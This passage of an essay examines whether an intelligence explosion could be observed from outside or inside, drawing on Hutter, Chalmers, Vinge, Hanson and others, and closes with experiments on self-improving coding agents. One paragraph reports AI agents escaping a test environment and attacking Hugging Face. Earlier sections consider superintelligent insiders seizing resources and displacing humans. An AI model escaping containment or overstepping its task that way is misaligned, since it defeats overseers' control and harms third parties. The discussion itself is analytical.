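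Slow motion also removes only a difference in speed. Hutter says it would let outsiders understand what was happening inside if intelligence had an upper limit and humans were not too far below it, but he thinks humans probably are far below it. In chess, for example, anyone can replay a game between two strong programs at one move an hour and see where every piece goes, but even a grandmaster may not understand why a rook retreated on move twenty. Slowing down a recording would make Vinge's "weakly superhuman" minds, which are merely fast, understandable, but it might not help with qualitatively better minds.

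Insiders could also choose to talk to outsiders. Hutter allows that they might slow down and supply information at the highest rate a human can digest, but he thinks this phase will be brief, after which intelligent interaction will be impossible. Speed alone would not make it impossible. If a person took ten seconds to answer, an insider running at 1,000 times human speed would experience a wait of almost three hours, and one running at a million times human speed would wait nearly four months. People conducted business by sailing ship with similar delays. A society of software minds could also run one of its members at human speed, using a thousandth of the usual computing power, and send it as an envoy. Hutter's better argument is that a human brain has a fixed capacity, however patient the insider is. The envoy would have to simplify, and the outsiders would have no way of knowing what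 it left out.

### Would it look like noise?

Hutter adds an argument from information theory. A software society has good reasons to compress its data, because compression saves memory and finding the regularities in data is a large part of understanding it. A compression program removes whatever a reader could predict from the rest. In English, for example, the letter after a *q* is almost always a *u*, so a good compressor uses almost no space to record it. Once the program has removed everything predictable, the remaining bits follow no pattern and look like the results of coin tosses.

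Hutter suggests that if insiders get better at compression as they become more intelligent, their society may look more and more like noise from outside. The mathematics behind this is a counting argument. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a description more than ten bits shorter than themselves, because there are too few short descriptions. Nearly every random string is therefore incompressible. A perfectly compressed record is also incompressible, since otherwise it could be compressed further, so an outsider who doesn't know the code has no pattern to distinguish it from noise.

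Hutter makes a related point about the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that contains every possible book. It contains no information, because the phrase "every possible book" describes it completely, and finding a particular book in it takes an address as long as the book. Hutter wonders whether a society that produces too much information might collapse in this way. This part of the argument is weak because it applies only to a society that produces text without any selection. Even a library of every possible line of 100 letters and spaces would need more than 10^143 lines, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

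The argument about compression is better, but real systems would not compress messages perfectly. No general procedure can find the shortest description of every string. Good compression also takes time, which beings whose main advantage is speed would have reason to save. It also makes messages fragile, because one wrong bit can garble everything after it. Engineers therefore add redundancy, which an outsider could look for.

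Even perfect compression would hide only the content of the messages, as encryption already does. Somebody who taps an encrypted connection sees apparently random bits, but can still find out which machines are communicating, when, and how much. Outsiders could also still recognize factories, count deliveries of silicon and copper, trace the power lines, and examine anything the insiders sent out.

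Heat may be a less useful sign than one would expect. A data centre that draws a gigawatt gives off a gigawatt of heat, even if its computers become a million times as efficient. An outsider measuring this heat could tell that a large computer was running, but not that it had become a million times more capable. In an outward explosion, heat would rise in step with the number of computers. Astronomers who look for distant civilisations rely on a version of this. Thermodynamic measurements, the last ones that Hutter thinks outsiders could still make, are therefore less informative about an inward explosion, even though that is where outsiders would need them most.

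Products are more revealing, though they can show that capability has exploded without showing whether intelligence has. Chalmers, replying to Hutter, thinks that even an inward explosion is likely to have external effects, though he doesn't say which. Elsewhere in the same reply, he imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. An outsider who couldn't follow any of that work would easily notice an atomic bomb. But the bomb wouldn't show whether it was made by a more intelligent being or by a team of ordinary physicists running about 160 million times faster than usual.

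Chalmers agrees with Hutter that outsiders will probably not observe the entire process. Their positions are closer than they seem, because outsiders can know that an explosion has taken place without having followed it. Hutter's more pessimistic conclusion fits a society that neither wants anything from outside nor sends anything out. Yet he also expects insiders to compete for computing power and never have enough of it. They would therefore have strong reason to buy or seize chips, energy and land from outsiders, who would notice in either case.

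### Competition for matter

An outward explosion would be easy to see, at least at first. If the insiders' computers weighed ten million tonnes and their mass doubled every year, they would weigh ten trillion tonnes after 20 years, which nobody could overlook. They would still make up less than one per cent of the Earth's mass after 42 years, but would roughly equal it after 49. Outsiders would have decades of warning, but anyone who judged the danger by the share of the planet already used would see little cause for worry during most of that time.

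Hutter questions whether any outsiders would remain to observe a singularity. He argues that they will soon have to compete with the insiders for resources and, because the insiders are more intelligent, can probably only flee. That may work for a while, but the speed of light is the only theoretical limit on how fast the virtual world can expand, and once it expands fast enough, nobody can escape. The outsiders then either cease to exist or become part of the expanding world. Chalmers's view is similarly bleak: he expects either a brief period of interaction with outsiders or sudden death.

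The economist Robin Hanson thought Hutter's paper was the best response to Chalmers he had read, apart from his own. But in the blog post *Hutter on Singularity*, he uses historical comparisons to dispute both the speed of the displacement and the claim that understanding becomes impossible. Farmers wanted land, and they displaced foragers wherever crops or herds could live, quickly relative to the time a farming economy took to double. Industry has needed much less land, and farms have survived many doublings of the industrial economy, though industry may eventually displace all of them. Hanson asks why anyone should expect old uses of land to disappear quickly if land isn't central to the next way of producing things.

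The answer depends on whether land would be central, which readers of the post debated in the comments. One argued that AI systems would need the Earth's surface to generate electricity and get rid of heat. The same commenter calculated that if they doubled in number every year, they would outnumber people by about 100,000 to one after fifty years. Another replied that solar panels work well on land too poor for wheat, and that such land is cheaper. Both could be right about different stages. An economy that doubles every year can begin in the deserts but would soon outgrow them, and "many doubling times" may be only a decade or two. Hanson's comparison is a good reason to expect a period of coexistence, but it is weaker evidence about how many years that period would last.

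Hanson points out that change was always faster inside farming societies than among foragers outside them, and faster in industrial cities than among farmers outside them. Outsiders had more trouble understanding the change as it sped up, but there was no sharp boundary where understanding became impossible. This evidence is useful because it comes from real outsiders, but it is limited because insiders and outsiders had the same kind of brain. A farmer's daughter could move to Manchester and learn how a cotton mill worked. History therefore supports Hanson where insiders are ahead in speed and knowledge, but it contains no case in which they were ahead in intelligence by more than one human can be ahead of another.

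### Keeping up by joining in

Hutter thinks that anyone who tries to keep up with an intelligence explosion by augmenting their brain will become an insider, because only the artificial part of the mind can keep growing. If an implant starts out equal to the brain and doubles in power every year, the brain supplies half of the combined thinking at first and about 0.1% after ten years. Hutter describes this as being gradually drawn into the inside world. Observers therefore have to become insiders to follow what happens, since those who stay outside lose track of it.

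Part of Hutter's argument is true by definition, because an outsider who speeds up to keep pace is no longer an outsider. The factual claim that no stable middle position exists is less certain. Instruments extend what people can observe without replacing their thinking. An astronomer with a telescope and a computer is still a biological human who understands a good deal about stars, and the same may hold for someone who studies an intelligence explosion with good instruments and summarising software. Hutter's choice becomes hard to avoid only when understanding an event requires holding more in mind at once than a human brain can.

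Those who join might also be able to report back, since nothing physical stops an augmented person from slowing down and describing what they saw. Like the envoy, they could pass on only as much as a human listener can absorb. Still, a simplified account from a former outsider who remembers what outsiders find puzzling might be the best evidence available.

### The opaque wall and the event horizon

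Vinge's claim concerns people who try to foresee an intelligence explosion, rather than those who watch one already happening. He suggested in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that science-fiction writers may have felt the problem first, because their job was to work out in detail what technology might do. More and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". Stories they could once have set millions of years ahead now seemed to belong just behind that wall.

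Vinge had run into this problem himself. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital (an online reference work on AI alignment and mathematics), quotes him recalling that he never wrote the important sequel to one of his early stories, which would have been about the first human with amplified intelligence. He once tried something similar, but the editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

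In an online discussion of Vinge's idea that included Vinge, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated whether anyone could understand "posthumans". Hal Finney opened with an analogy he called attractive: posthumans will be to humans as humans are to insects. If so, we could no more analyse their behaviour than an insect could understand human society. But insects fail to understand society because they have no theories at all, not because they are some number of steps below humans on a scale. People can write things down, build instruments, test guesses and pass on the results, so it isn't obvious that posthumans would be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond an insect's.

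Vinge expected people to see the wall coming, which makes his position more modest than the image of a wall suggests. He listed symptoms to look for beforehand, including automation taking over higher and higher levels of work and ideas spreading faster. When he began writing, radical ideas seemed to take decades to become familiar. By 1993 it felt more like eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. These signs are vague, and ordinary technical progress could produce all of them.

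Many writers compare the singularity to a black hole. In a 2007 piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky named the "Event Horizon" as one of three schools of thought about the singularity, alongside accelerating change and the intelligence explosion. Eden argues that a singularity would be a discontinuity because we can't foresee or understand what follows the arrival of superintelligence, just as we can't see into a black hole without crossing its horizon.

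The black hole comparison in some ways fits Hutter's outsiders better than Vinge's forecasters. According to Physics Today's *Introducing the black hole*, an observer who follows the matter of a collapsing star inwards will see the end of the collapse, but after crossing the horizon can no more turn back than reverse time. An observer who watches from far away is safe but does not see the end. The choice between joining an intelligence explosion and losing sight of it is much the same, and Hutter writes that an inward explosion might resemble a black hole watched from a safe distance.

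The comparison with a black hole is also inaccurate in other respects. A black hole's horizon blocks every signal for all outside observers. Nothing comparable stops heat, products or messages from leaving a society of software minds, and how much outsiders understand of these depends on what they know. The apparent change in speed is also reversed, as Hutter notes. A distant observer sees an astronaut falling towards a black hole slow down and never quite disappear, whereas outsiders would see insiders speed up. Even a black hole is less opaque than the metaphor implies, because astronomers can measure its mass and spin from outside.

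The singularity metaphor confuses being unable to predict an event with being unable to observe it. A prediction horizon limits what forecasters can see from the present, and it can recede as events come closer. Nobody can say today when the next large earthquake will strike Tokyo, but everybody there will know when it does. An event can also be easy to predict and impossible to observe, like the final stage of a star's collapse. Even if Vinge was right that we can't forecast life after superintelligence, people alive at the time might still recognise it.

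### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, tries to prove that some kind of prediction horizon must exist. He claims that nobody can precisely and consistently predict which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know its ultimate goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

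This argument is fairly convincing for an unaided human who has to predict every decision in time to use the prediction, but it doesn't extend much further. Someone with a copy of the system could run the copy first and read off its answer without becoming more intelligent. The person and the copy together would be more intelligent than the person alone, but the definition doesn't exclude that combination. Predicting most of a superintelligence's decisions isn't contradictory either. For example, a person can reasonably guess that a self-driving car with a superhuman mind will stop at a red light.

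Yampolskiy concedes that forecasts better than chance remain possible, though he says they will be least reliable for very intelligent systems in unfamiliar situations. He also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to simple rules. Some are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out exactly how the grid will look after a million steps is to run them all. By ignoring fine detail, Israeli and Goldenfeld found simpler automata that correctly follow the large-scale behaviour of some irreducible ones, so a process can be predictable in outline even when its details are not.

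As an agent becomes more intelligent, its individual actions may become harder to predict while the outcome becomes easier to predict. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty and gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves. If they could, they would have been able to play as well as it did. But they knew that it would try to win. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, as somebody becomes more confident in a chess program's strength, they become less sure of its next move and more sure of the final result.

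Chess ratings put numbers on this. According to *Depth of Satisficing* (2015), a blog post on chess research, a lead of 100 Elo points predicts that the stronger player will take 64 per cent of the points and the weaker one 36 per cent. The standard formula for a lead of *d* points is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

and it gives 91 per cent for a lead of 400 and 99 per cent for a lead of 800. Now suppose a spectator can do no better than to give each of 20 possible moves an equal chance. The probability of guessing 40 moves in a row is about 1 in 10^52. The same spectator, knowing only the ratings, can say that a player with an 800-point lead will almost certainly win. Even a modest lead becomes decisive over time. In a match of 100 games without draws, a player who wins 64 per cent of them on average will come out ahead more than 99 times out of 100.

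Arbital adds a thought experiment to show that this kind of uncertainty differs from ordinary noise. A spectator estimates how likely each of Deep Blue's possible moves is, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The spectator has the same expectations about each player's next move, but very different expectations about the result of the game. If Deep Blue makes a move that looked unlikely, its opponent should worry, because Deep Blue has probably seen something that everyone else missed, whereas the opponent should be pleased if RandomBlue makes the same move.

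The comparison between Deep Blue and RandomBlue bears on Hutter's noise argument. An outsider who looks only at the moves may be unable to tell an expert from a random number generator, but one who sees the results can tell them apart immediately. The comparison also counts against a rule of thumb in Yampolskiy's paper, that the amount of surprise is roughly proportional to the difference in intelligence between the agent and whoever is trying to predict it. RandomBlue surprises people as often as Deep Blue does but plays far worse.

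Prediction would be harder in practice than in chess, which has fixed rules, a known goal and a definite end. The forecast "It will win" is useful only if one knows what counts as winning. Yampolskiy notes that the goals of real systems may be vague or unknown, and that there are many ways to reach a desirable state of the world, most of them undesirable. A forecaster might correctly predict that a system will cure a disease but fail to predict whether it will do so in a way people find acceptable.

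Some predictions about a superintelligence don't depend on knowing its goal. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who proposed using the laws of physics to rule out some futures. He also quotes Bostrom, who expected a superintelligence to colonise space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Bostrom suggested that competing agents would behave in ways economists could partly foresee, and that the values of the people who built the first superintelligence would be a guide to the rest of its behaviour. Predictions based on physical limits are the safest of these. The prediction based on the builders' values assumes that they succeed in giving the system the values they intend.

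Yampolskiy also describes a harder case, called strong cognitive uncontainability, in which an agent might win by means that people could not have invented and would not understand even if they glimpsed them beforehand. The usual argument for this is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth could do, although both had the same kind of brain. The comparison is fair for prediction, but a tenth-century cook who came across a refrigerator would soon notice that it kept meat fresh, without understanding how, and would be unlikely to mistake it for a natural object.

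Arbital applies much the same reasoning to a giant alien machine. Its discoverers might not know what it was for, but if they found metal pipes that kept their shape and superconducting cables that carried power efficiently, they could infer that something intelligent had designed it for some purpose. Hutter's outsiders, who are supposed to see only an interesting physical phenomenon, could reason the same way. The inference can fail, though. Blood vessels are efficient pipes that nobody designed, and a machine based on unknown physics might contain nothing its discoverers could recognise as a good solution to a problem.

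Unlike the discoverers of an alien machine, people who lived through a singularity on Earth would remember that the strange object used to be a data centre and would know who built it. Hutter doubts that outsiders could still connect what they saw with intelligence, but this doubt is more plausible for those people's remote descendants, or for astronomers on another planet, than for anyone who was there when the singularity began.

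## Arguments about what participants would experience

According to Hutter, insiders might notice even less than outsiders. He pictures them in a virtual world similar to the online game Second Life, populated by scanned human minds. As long as the computers running this world stay the same, he expects life there to resemble ours, with inventions, fashions and art. The inhabitants could copy objects easily, but they couldn't build a faster computer, because a virtual machine can only use the power of the real one running it. Hutter considers an intelligence explosion implausible in such a world, even if its inhabitants improve their algorithms. He also claims that they might notice nothing even if the real computers became faster without limit.

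### A uniform speed-up

A simulation calculates its world in steps. Each step might cover a thousandth of a second of virtual time and work out the next state of everything in the world, including minds and clocks, from the present one. A faster computer gets through more steps per real second, but the steps and their order are the same. The inhabitants' thoughts are part of those steps, so they would think exactly what they would have thought on a slower machine, including any thoughts about how fast time was passing. Nobody inside would know if the operators switched the machine off for a year between two steps.

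Hutter concludes that if minds and their surroundings speed up together, nothing changes for the insiders, except that the outside world slows down if they have a window onto it. Suppose they run at (1 − *t*)^−2 times human speed, where *t* is real time in years. Adding up this speed from the start gives the subjective time that has passed for them:

subjective years = 1/(1 − *t*) − 1

| Real years | Speed (human = 1) | Subjective years | How long an outside second seems |
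|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 4 seconds |
| 0.9 | 100 | 9 | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 99 | 2.8 hours |
| 0.999 | 1,000,000 | 999 | 11.6 days |

Subjective time grows without limit as *t* approaches 1, so the insiders would have an endless future before the first outside year ended. To them, the outside universe would keep slowing and never reach the end of that year. Outsiders would seem slow, but no less intelligent than before.

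Infinite speed alone would not produce an endless future. If speed grew only as 1/√(1 − *t*), it would become infinite at the end of the year, but the insiders would have lived just two years by then. For their future to be endless, speed has to grow at least as fast as 1/(1 − *t*), which is roughly how it grows on Yudkowsky's schedule. A real computer would also have a maximum speed. If that were a million times human speed, the outside world would stop slowing for the insiders once they reached it, and they would then live a million years for every year outside.

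Growth that looks explosive from outside can seem gradual or steady to participants. In the table's example, computing speed is rising by about 20 per cent per subjective year after nine subjective years, by 2 per cent after 99 and by 0.2 per cent after 999. On Yudkowsky's schedule, it doubles every two subjective years for ever, so a historian inside would see Moore's law continue. Hutter therefore expects insiders to experience progress at a normal pace.

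His inverse comparison with an astronaut who falls into a black hole also applies to the participants. Distant observers never see the astronaut disappear, but the astronaut hits the singularity after a finite time by their own watch. In the speed-up, the distant observer waits only a year, while the participants have unlimited time, so the singularity would still lie in their future however long they lived. The cases differ because strong gravity slows a clock relative to clocks far away, whereas extra computing power speeds up the clocks in a simulation. An astronaut who hovered just above the horizon would see the outside universe speed up, but the participants would see it almost stop.

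### Speeding up only the mind, or only its surroundings

Hutter then separates the speed of an agent from the speed of its environment. For example, a doctor on a virtual ward might receive one laboratory result an hour. If the doctor and the ward both run ten times faster, the doctor still has one subjective hour to think about each result. If only the doctor speeds up, the doctor has ten hours for each result, which allows more careful reasoning but makes results seem scarce and the laboratory painfully slow. If only the ward speeds up, the doctor receives ten results an hour and has six minutes for each, so the doctor makes decisions with more information but less thought.

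If a doctor can do ten hours of thinking in one hour, whether the doctor has become more intelligent depends on whose time is used as the measure. To patients, for whom only an hour has passed, the doctor makes better decisions. Hutter expects limits on how much information an agent can use and on how much it can learn by thinking about the same few facts.

He concludes that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion. If an agent and its environment speed up equally, the agent makes the same decisions, only sooner. Similarly, if two programs always give the same answers but one is faster, it isn't obvious that the faster one is more intelligent. In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, where perfect play is easy to learn, a perfect player running a million times faster would play a million times as many games, but it wouldn't play them any better.

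Tic-tac-toe is an extreme case. Many AI programs give better answers the longer they run. For example, a chess program given a minute per move will usually beat the same program given a second. Hutter admits that speed and intelligence are hard to separate clearly, and Chalmers agrees.

The boundary is especially hard to draw when insiders deal with outsiders. If an uploaded engineer and everything around her run 1,000 times faster, she will not think she has become a better engineer, but a customer outside who orders a bridge design on Monday and gets nearly three years' work on Tuesday may well think so.

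### How insiders might find out

Chalmers is more inclined than Hutter to think insiders would notice an explosion. He accepts that they might be unable to detect a uniform speed-up, but he expects their world to contain unaccelerated processes they could compare themselves with. He names none, but dated newspapers from outside would serve. In the example above, insiders would receive less than eleven months of newspapers in nine years of their lives. Hutter's exception for a window is therefore a large one, since anybody who plotted the insiders' calendar against the newspapers' dates could work out how fast the insiders were accelerating and when their speed would become infinite in outside time.

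The speed of light is another fixed standard. A signal needs about 0.13 seconds to travel the length of the equator. That would feel like 22 minutes to a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, and like a day and a half at a million times. As a virtual society spread over several continents sped up, its members would gradually have to exchange messages, as if by letter, instead of talking live. The operators could hide the delay by making every mind wait for the slowest signal, but then the delay would limit how fast the world could run.

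The factories that supply new hardware would have to accelerate too, since an insider at 100 times human speed would experience a three-month delivery as a 25-year wait. Insiders could then compare the factories with things that had not accelerated, such as tides and harvests.

Chalmers adds that changes in algorithms are likely to make qualitative differences, which would show up even during a speed explosion. For example, an insider might look for a name in an alphabetical list of a million entries. Reading from the top takes half a million look-ups on average. Repeatedly checking the middle entry and discarding the half that can't contain the name takes about 20. A faster computer shortens both searches on the outside clock but not on the virtual clock. Switching to the better method saves time on both clocks, so insiders could measure the improvement without seeing outside.

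Chalmers suggests we can separate improvements in speed from improvements in algorithms reasonably well, and then stipulate which count as increases in "intelligence". This seems sensible, and it limits Hutter's result to improvements in speed.

Hutter's conclusion depends on the assumption that all the extra computing power goes into running the same world faster, with every part sped up equally. Given this assumption, the conclusion is close to certain, because the steps of the simulation don't change. But Hutter gives little reason to think that insiders would use their computing power this way, and parts of his paper suggest that they wouldn't. He expects them to compete for it, and anyone who won more than their neighbours could think faster or better than them.

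He also considers using the extra computing power to add more minds at the old speed, in which case no individual becomes more intelligent, even if the group does. From these two cases he infers that individual insiders won't experience an intelligence explosion "in any case". This inference leaves out a third option, giving each mind more computing power per step of virtual time. Later in the paper he does let computing power per individual grow, and argues that evolutionary pressure would then make individuals more intelligent. Such insiders could tell that something had happened, since problems they couldn't solve a year earlier would now be easy.

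Hutter calls his scenarios caricatures. He says a real virtual world would probably contain minds of differing speed and intelligence, but that an explosion might still be unobservable. This conclusion seems hasty, because every insider in a mixed society could compare itself with the others. Hutter himself notes that fast minds would experience slower social progress than slow ones. While an average member of such a society experienced ten years, a member running ten times as fast would experience a century, and one running at a tenth of the average speed would experience one year. The fast member might find society stagnant, while the slow one would hardly recognise it after each year it experienced.

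### Accounts of a gradual transition

Other writers expect participants to find the transition gradual, without assuming that anyone lives in a simulation. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicts growth rates that remain finite but become so extreme that they appear to "rupture the fabric of human history". He expects the change to look this way to unenhanced biological humans, while people who merge with their technology will become vastly more intelligent and be able to follow what is happening.

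In *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil imagines 1,000 scientists, each 1,000 times more intelligent than today's and 1,000 times faster, for whom a calendar year would be like a millennium. He also expects the twenty-first century to produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the early 2000s. That averages 200 years of progress per calendar year, which an unenhanced person could hardly keep up with. Someone who thought 200 times faster would experience one year of progress per subjective year, the same as a reader of the book when it came out.

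In *So what is the singularity?*, Kurzweil defines the singularity as the point when technical progress becomes too fast for non-enhanced human intelligence to follow, and he dates it to 2045. If everybody had chosen enhancement by then, nobody would lose track, and perhaps nobody would experience a break. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts Kurzweil's unmistakable break with Altman's gradual change, but Kurzweil's chapter describes a break only for people without enhancement.

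In June 2025 Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the takeoff had started and was so far much less weird than it seemed it should be. He thinks people get used to each advance, so that soon after being amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, they wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. Because expectations rise along with capabilities, he predicts that living through the transition will probably feel "impressive but manageable". The people he describes mostly have ordinary brains, so they are outsiders in Hutter's terms, even though they use the technology.

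Altman also argues from the shape of the curve, writing that exponential growth always looks vertical looking forward and flat looking back. If a quantity doubles every year, it always grows 1,024-fold over the next ten years, and its level ten years ago was always about a thousandth of its current level. Because this holds in every year, no year stands out as the start of the explosion. Kurzweil's "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend is supposed to become noticeable, doesn't pick out a special year either, because its position depends on the scale of the graph. Altman's argument doesn't extend to hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling times shrink, so anyone whose own thinking had not sped up could see that the last years were different.

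The writer Kevin Kelly instead concludes from the same smoothness that transitions of this sort are "completely imperceptible" from within, as quoted in Snarkmarket's *The Perpetual History of Covert Wonder*. Kelly republished his essay *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) after twenty years, with an added note calling the technological singularity an ongoing illusion that will always seem about to happen, even if the shift has already taken place. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered the original essay by saying that his metaphor referred to a black hole's event horizon, not to a point of infinity. They may disagree less than they appear to, because a horizon that exists for people at a distance could be one that nobody notices crossing.

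Getting used to a change is different from not noticing it. In a sealed world where everything sped up equally, the people inside would have nothing to notice, so questioning them would not reveal the speed-up. People who have got used to AI, however, can say if asked what computers do now that they couldn't do in 2020. Altman relies on this when he asks readers to think back to 2020 and consider how a prediction of something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded.

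Altman extrapolates from how people reacted to the first few years of capable chatbots to a future in which AI might do a decade's research in a month. People who adapt easily to one major new ability a year might not adapt to one a day. A change that is smooth for society as a whole can also be abrupt for individuals, and Altman concedes that whole classes of jobs will disappear. Even if he is right about how the transition will feel, it could still be dangerous. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, reads parts of Altman's essay as an attempt to convince people that everything will be fine, when he thinks that by default it won't be.

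Not everybody close to the technology has got used to it. In *Import AI 458*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, discusses a graph that combines AI models' scores on more than 40 benchmarks (Clark, 2026). He told his audience that they would see a bunch of lines going up, while he felt "a sense of vertigo" because he knew a little about what lay behind them. Someone who only used the products from day to day might not have felt this. Vertigo and its absence are both poor evidence of how fast AI is progressing, since people can misjudge even how much AI speeds up their own work.

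### Has an explosion that nobody perceives happened?

Hutter compares his question about an intelligence explosion that nobody experiences to the puzzle of whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. The answer depends on whether "sound" means pressure waves in the air, which the tree makes, or the experience of hearing them, which nobody has. An intelligence explosion is defined only as a rapid rise in intelligence, so if that rise took place, the explosion happened whether or not anyone perceived it.

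It is harder to say whether anyone could find out. An event that nobody notices can still be detectable. About 780,000 years ago, the Earth's magnetic poles changed places. Probably nobody alive at the time noticed, but geologists can tell it happened from the direction in which old lava is magnetised.

A software society could leave very good records of its past. Hutter mentions that insiders might keep backup copies of themselves in case a dangerous hobby went wrong. They could also start up a ten-year-old copy, give it today's problems and count how many steps of virtual time it needed. Historians can't test people from the past this way. The insiders' data might look like noise to outsiders, but outsiders could still read the computer's log of how many steps it ran per second.

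To hide a speed-up from both insiders and later historians, somebody would have to seal the virtual world, accelerate every part of it equally and destroy the logs outside. The inhabitants would then have missed a speed explosion, but their intelligence would not have risen, because they would have had the same thoughts on a slow computer. A rise in their intelligence would change what they could do in a given number of virtual steps, and old copies of the inhabitants, old exams or old unsolved problems would show the change unless someone had erased them.

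People can also perceive the same events but apply different criteria for what counts as a singularity. Soon after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Altman said that the world was now in the singularity. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the world was not in the singularity, because the agents had been pursuing a task that people gave them, had set no goals of their own and could not sustain themselves. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that on Altman's gradual account, each new capability could count as another sign that the transformation has arrived, which makes the claim very hard to refute.

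Hutter thinks that clarifying what intelligence is would be one way, and maybe the only way, to make progress on his question. Insiders with perfect records would have to do the same. They could compare themselves with an old backup to see exactly which problems they had learned to solve, but they would still have to decide which of those problems test intelligence.

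## Experiments with self-improving AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor. Researchers can already compare old and new versions of an agent, as Hutter's insiders would need to do. They can keep every version, give old and new ones the same tasks, and check whether the newer ones are also better at making improvements.

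That last check matters because a program can change itself without any prospect of an explosion. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, mentions computer viruses that rewrite their own code to escape detection but work no better as a result. A program that does improve itself may soon stop improving. Yampolskiy gives the example of a compiler that speeds up other programs and is run on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more passes nothing would change. The total gain would be about a quarter.

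An agent has several parts that it could work on, and they differ in how easily a change feeds into the next round.

| What the agent changes | What closes the loop |
|---|---|
| Its prompts and tools | The agent uses them when it next edits itself |
| The rest of its code | The same, if this code controls how it edits itself |
| Training data | Somebody trains a model on the data, and that model prepares the next data |
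| A model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) | The retrained model takes over the research |
| The design of its successor | Somebody builds the successor, and it designs the next one |

Improving an agent by changing its prompts and code takes little time or computing, since an agent can rewrite a prompt in minutes. However, a better prompt mostly brings out abilities that the language model already has. Changing the model's weights or its successor's design could improve those abilities, but each round includes at least one training run. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and adds, "We are not there yet".

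### From proofs to tests

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the purest version of the self-improvement loop. His Gödel machine is a program that may rewrite any of its own software, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility, a measure of how well it can expect to achieve its goals. As *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out, the software it may rewrite includes the part that searches for proofs. A Gödel machine could therefore improve its own method of finding improvements.

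The need for proofs also makes a Gödel machine impractical. A programmer might guess that an AI agent would benefit from a tool for running tests, but a tool that helps one language model can make another perform worse, and nobody knows how to prove in advance which will happen. A Gödel machine would have to pass up every improvement of this kind.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with an experiment. They began with a single coding agent, which consisted of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Their system then repeated four steps:

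1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scorers with few offspring have the best chance, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes one new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough it gets 50 more, and on one benchmark the best agents go on to 200.
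4. The agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real Python software, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks that the researchers used during the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The smaller gain is more trustworthy, because the best score among 80 agents on a test of 50 tasks is probably due in part to luck.

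The archive mattered. Twice in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, a new agent did worse than its parent but still led to one better than all its predecessors. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest agent, one bad change made later progress harder. They also ran an experiment in which the original agent did all the rewriting, even as the agents it produced got better. Performance improved early on, but the gains quickly tailed off. This is evidence for a self-improvement loop, since better coding agents seem to have been better at rewriting coding agents.

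The improvements also carried over to other language models. Running on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, while the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent. Transfer between benchmarks was weaker and uneven. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original's score, but the one that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, up from the original's 20 per cent.

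The language model, the benchmarks and the rules for choosing parents stayed fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine could therefore improve how it used Claude, but not Claude itself. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept producing gains.

### Agents that rewrite their own method of improvement

An agent with a high score does not necessarily produce good offspring. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore rates an agent by the results of all its descendants. Its designers proved that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of this measure could do everything a Gödel machine does. In practice, the Huxley-Gödel Machine has to estimate the value from the few descendants that already exist, and each costs money to produce and test.

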